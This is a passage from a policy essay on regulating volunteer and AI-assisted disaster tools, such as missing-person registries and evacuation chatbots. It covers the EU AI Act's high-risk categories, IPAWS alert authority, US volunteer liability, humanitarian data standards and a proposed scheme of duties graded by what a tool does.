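Suppose a flood hits an Italian town and volunteers have 400 addresses of people asking for help. If a model ranks them by urgency and the fire brigade sends its boats in that order, the model is probably high-risk. Leaving the decision to a dispatcher doesn't change this, because the Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that only alerts a human call-taker to life-threatening calls waiting in a queue. If the model just sorts the requests by street, it may qualify for an exception for narrow preparatory tasks. If the same software ranks the same requests by urgency for boat owners whom the state doesn't recognize as an emergency service, the high-risk category doesn't seem to apply at all.

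Other common volunteer tools also fall outside the high-risk category. The Commission's examples of uses that aren't high-risk include transcribing emergency calls, modeling how a wildfire may spread and watching social media for signs of a disaster, as long as the system isn't meant to decide when or where to send responders. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that advises residents on whether to evacuate is outside the category because it doesn't send responders, even though giving that advice is one of the most dangerous things a volunteer tool can do.

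These distinctions come from a draft, and a final version could change them. The Commission took comments on the draft until July 23, 2026, according to its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. A registry's face search may also fall into a different high-risk category, for systems that identify people at a distance by comparing them with a database.

Some lighter duties already apply. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* mentions transparency requirements for chatbots, whose providers must generally make sure people know they are dealing with AI. An organization that publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that the text is AI-written, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A volunteer group that has a named person check each warning would therefore already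 meet the requirement.

If a volunteer in Spain builds a tool on a company's model, a Spanish authority would normally supervise the tool. The amended text on EUR-Lex gives the EU's AI Office exclusive power mainly over systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and over very large platforms and search engines.

### Who may send official alerts in the United States

US authorities send emergency alerts to phones, radio and television through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS). The Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026) explains that only the president and authorized federal, state, local, territorial and tribal bodies can use it. More than 1,600 authorities use it, according to FEMA's *Alerting Authorities*.

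FEMA describes four steps for an agency that wants to join its alert system. The agency's staff complete an online course of about two hours, and the agency then buys compatible software, signs an agreement with FEMA, and applies for permission to send particular types of alert in a defined area. A state official has to review and sign the application, unless the applicant is a tribal government. None of the steps deals with the use of language models. Permission also doesn't guarantee a good message, since most of the official alerts that Olson and colleagues examined lacked at least one of the five basic contents.

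A volunteer group can't get this permission for itself, but it can still warn people through its own app, website or text messages. The main difference from an official phone alert is reach. An official alert goes to every compatible phone in the area whose owner hasn't opted out, including visitors' phones, while Watch Duty can reach only people who have installed its app. Federal rules also restrict the use of the official alert tones, so a volunteer app needs its own alert sound.

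Volunteers can do more with the US Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS) by reading alerts than by sending them. IPAWS alerts use the Common Alerting Protocol, an international format with separate fields for the sender, area and expiry time. Another field shows whether the alert is real, an exercise or a test. Software that checks this field can avoid passing on a test as a real tsunami warning.

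### Who pays if a volunteer's mistake hurts someone?

The US Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 protects some volunteers from paying damages for ordinary carelessness. They must be working essentially without pay for a nonprofit organization or a government body, and acting within the responsibilities of their role. If a volunteer for a registered charity mistypes a shelter's address and a family drives to the wrong town, the act will probably protect the volunteer.

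The act leaves out much of the volunteer work done on the first night of a disaster. It protects people who volunteer for an organization, so a programmer working alone isn't covered, and six friends in a chat group might have to persuade a court that they count as an organization. The act doesn't protect the organization itself or its paid staff, and it doesn't cover gross negligence or conscious, flagrant indifference to people's safety. Someone who reads three messages reporting a wrong evacuation route and leaves the route online for two days may fall under one of those exceptions. A volunteer may also need a lawyer to win under the act, and a student may not be able to afford one.

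State laws add to this protection or attach conditions to it. Most Good Samaritan laws were written for people who give medical aid at the scene, so they are of limited help here.

Liability law therefore favors joining an organization, as do other parts of this history. A lone builder could ask an existing nonprofit to adopt the tool. Because the nonprofit would take on the risk, it might reasonably want to see the code and data first, which takes time.

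### Standards written for aid organizations

Three voluntary standards go further than the law in most countries. The *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (third edition, 2024), applies data-protection principles to aid work and has chapters on biometrics and AI. According to the handbook, consent is often a weak justification for collecting personal data in an emergency, because a person who has to hand over a fingerprint to get food has no real choice. An organization should therefore usually have another justification and still explain what it is doing.

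The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, issued its *Data Responsibility Guidelines* in 2021. They cover data about places as well as people, because a list of clinics can be dangerous in a conflict even if it names no patients. The guidelines recommend sorting data by the harm its exposure could cause, assessing the risks before a project starts, and agreeing in advance how to handle a leak.

The Signal Code, which the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative published in 2017, is based on five rights of people in a crisis: information, protection from harm, privacy and security, a say in how others use data about them, and correction and redress. These rights can conflict. For example, a gallery of missing people's faces serves the right to information but weakens the right to privacy. The code has no formula for choosing between them.

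The Red Cross and OCHA have staff who apply such standards, and other large aid organizations use them as models for their own policies. Nobody can enforce them against a stranger with a laptop, who has probably never heard of them. They also assume an organization with managers, partners and some time. Still, one person could meet a fair part of them before launching a registry:

| What the standards call for | Possible on the first night | Has to wait |
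|---|---|---|
| A clear purpose and no unnecessary data | One sentence on the form, and no field for an identity number | Deleting data once the purpose ends |
| Sorting data by possible harm | Marking each field public or private | Review by someone who knows the area |
| Assessing risks | Asking a language model how a stalker, a thief or the police might misuse the site | A written assessment that other people have read |
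| Correction and redress | A private link for changing or removing a report | Answering people whom someone else listed |
| A plan for leaks | A second person who can shut the site down | Contacting everyone affected |

The work in the middle column might take an hour with a model's help, but a lone builder will fail at the work in the last column. If only 1 percent of the 82,610 reports on Bastidas's site led to a request for correction or removal, and each request took five minutes, handling them would take about 69 hours. The standards would be much easier to follow if they came with a one-page version and a ready-made registry that included the private fields and the removal link.

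### What each proposal would have prevented

Registering or vetting tools before a disaster could reduce duplication. If Venezuelans had agreed in May 2026 on one or two registries, a mother and a nurse would have been much more likely to choose the same one in June. But Bastidas didn't think of his site until half an hour after the earthquakes, so it couldn't have been registered in May. Vetting people makes more sense than vetting tools now that code takes only hours to write. But Henrico County's training takes up to eight hours per person. At that rate, preparing 50 volunteers can take 400 hours, and some will have moved away before the next storm. An agency can enforce vetting by refusing to work with anyone it hasn't vetted, but it can't stop residents from using an unvetted site.

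Open official data feeds would have prevented the false reassurance that Fadurudeen's weather assistant gave when it couldn't access alerts. Where agencies already write alerts in a standard format, opening the feed costs little. Data on shelters and road closures costs more, because staff have to keep it current. *Three Principles for Disaster Preparedness and Response in State and Local Government* (Roache, 2026) advises agencies to maintain lists of services before a disaster and gather them in one place, as Los Angeles County did for survivors of the 2025 fires with help from Code for America. If agencies also publish this information in a form that software can read, volunteers don't have to copy it by hand. Legislatures can require this, and funders can make it a condition of a grant, but neither could have made the Venezuelan government publish an honest count of the missing.

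A shared data format also addresses duplication, without requiring anyone to close a site. Adopting one would take little work because the People Finder Interchange Format already exists. The main drawback is that mistakes and private details spread to more sites, which makes them harder to delete.

International agencies could do much to enforce a shared format. Silicon Canals notes that UN updates on Venezuela relied heavily on data from citizen platforms, and argues that this gave the platforms legitimacy without any governance. An agency that wants the data could set terms, such as importing and publicizing only registries that use the format and keep phone numbers private.

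Putting an operator's name and a closing date on every tool would tell families whom to ask about their data and address the problem of abandoned lists. Adding them takes two minutes. The closing date can be provisional, and the hosting company could freeze the page on that date unless someone renews it. A public name is a bad idea where the builder fears retaliation, as the creator of Venezuela Reporta did. In those cases, an organization abroad could be the public contact and keep the builder's name private.

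A trusted body that takes over the data would have settled the question that Bastidas's team left open in July. It would need storage, staff to handle requests and a willingness to accept records that strangers collected in a hurry. It could also become a target, as the Red Cross did in the 2022 breach. A handover is easiest to arrange before the first report arrives. The form could include a box labeled "If this site closes, give my report to the Red Cross," provided that the Red Cross has agreed. Calling every family afterward for permission would take far longer. The custodian could refuse badly kept data but couldn't force anyone to hand data over, so this proposal depends on goodwill unless a data-protection authority steps in.

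AI and hosting companies could prevent the kind of security flaw found in the 2025 scan of Lovable apps. A company can make every new database private by default and warn a builder who is about to publish a table of phone numbers. It can also raise traffic limits in a declared disaster, which might have kept alluda.online from collapsing. Its coding assistant could suggest an existing registry when someone asks for a new one. These safeguards reach people who build alone and won't have read any handbook. They require some engineering work and free hosting from the companies. An automatic block will also sometimes stop a legitimate site during a disaster, so builders need a quick way to override it or reach a human. Companies could introduce these safeguards now, but it is less certain that they would keep them without legal pressure.

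Public funding addresses the exhaustion of volunteers and the abandonment of their tools. Two maintainers at $100,000 each and $50,000 for hosting and security tests would cost $250,000 a year, which is in the range of Munro's estimate for paying everyone who processed Haiti's messages. A funder can require published error rates and a plan for closing the service. But the service may avoid embarrassing its funder. Silicon Canals warns of a related problem, that volunteers who fill the gap well make it easier for a government to fail. Public money for a lasting service at least keeps some of the responsibility with the public.

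Company safeguards and open feeds look like the best place to begin, because they improve tools even when the builders do nothing extra. Advance vetting looks like the weakest option for tools, though it remains valuable for people who will work inside an agency. Setting a closing date takes so little effort that it hardly needs justifying.

### Duties that rise with what a tool does

It would be silly to treat a list of places to donate socks like an evacuation service. A graded scheme could set a few duties for every tool and add more as the possible harm grows:

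| What the tool does | Duties before launch | Duties within three days |
|---|---|---|
| Lists places, such as donation points | A contact, a closing date and a time on every entry | A second person with the passwords |
| Holds personal data | All of the above, plus private contact details, a removal link and a security test | A written risk assessment and an agreed custodian |
| Tells people whether to evacuate, or rescuers where to go | All of the above, plus live official alerts where they exist, tests on past events and a person on duty | Published errors, and outside review of the tests |

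The grade depends on the function, whether or not the tool uses AI. Someone relying on an hour-old road report can drive into a fire whether the report came from a chatbot or a spreadsheet. AI affects how builders meet the duties, because a chatbot needs far more test questions than a page with ten fixed entries.

A new feature can move a tool up a grade without its builder noticing. Alluda.online began as a map of donation points and later let residents ask for goods, so it had to handle information about people in need. If Bagyo.app's agent started directing families to shelters as well as donors to relief centers, it would move straight to the top grade. A simple rule is to check the table again whenever someone adds a feature.

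Existing European law doesn't follow this order. The GDPR regulates the middle grade most heavily, while a volunteer chatbot that gives evacuation advice falls outside the AI Act's emergency category as the Commission has drafted it. Lawmakers could fix this by adding automated evacuation advice to the high-risk list. They would need to write the duties so that a small nonprofit could meet them, or only large companies would offer such advice.

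For the middle grade, the delay seems worth it. More than 40,000 people appeared on Bastidas's site within a day, roughly 1,700 an hour. Another hour spent on private fields and a security test would have delayed about that many reports by an hour, and probably fewer, since the site was still little known. If the risk of a leak without the test were one in ten, as in the Lovable scan, the expected number of reports with leaked details over the site's life would be about 8,300. An hour's delay is sometimes worse than a leaked phone number, for example if rescuers could use a report to find someone under rubble. But families mostly use registries to learn who is safe, and a builder who disagrees can publish a bare form first and keep every entry hidden until the test is done.

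The top grade needs an exception for witnesses. Someone on a beach in Chile who sees the sea draw back should not have to test anything before telling people. The duties should apply to services that issue advice, not to people or maps that pass on what somebody saw with the time and source attached. Some false reports will get through this exception, but they would spread by phone anyway.

### Slower help and hostile governments

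The Venezuelan government could easily have abused rules of this kind. With the power to license registries, it would have had legal grounds to close the sites that contradicted its count of the missing, and it could have demanded the builders' names and the families' phone numbers in applications. Officials who insisted that only their own information was true could have exploited even a sensible rule against publishing unverified information.

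An official monopoly on warnings can fail even when officials are not hostile. State and local officials in Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama did not use the broadcast alert system to warn of Hurricane Katrina before it made landfall, according to a review cited by the Congressional Research Service. Some officials reportedly avoid such alerts because they fear causing panic. If only official bodies could issue warnings, residents would have no other source when those bodies issued none.

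The best reply is to keep the duties without requiring a license, so that nobody would need a government's permission to publish. Hosting companies, funders, aid agencies and news organizations would apply the scheme by deciding what to host, pay for, import or link to, and a builder turned away by one could try another. Most of the duties also hinder a hostile state. Police who seize a server can't read phone numbers the site never collected, and a custodian abroad can preserve a list that the government wants to erase.

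A weakness of this reply is that private companies also give in to governments, and a host that receives an official complaint about an "unsafe" registry may find it easier to take the site down than to investigate. The scheme would therefore need companies to publish such demands, give the builder a chance to answer within hours and let the builder download the data before any closure. Countries with independent courts could require this by law, but elsewhere it would depend on the company's willingness to resist official pressure.

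The complaint about speed is harder to dismiss, because a list of duties will deter some people from building anything. After a widely reported earthquake, that may do no harm, because there are usually too many registries already. In a small town that the news has missed, the person who gives up may be the only one who was going to try. That is a good reason to limit the first grade of duties to a contact, a closing date and a time on each entry, which anyone can add quickly.
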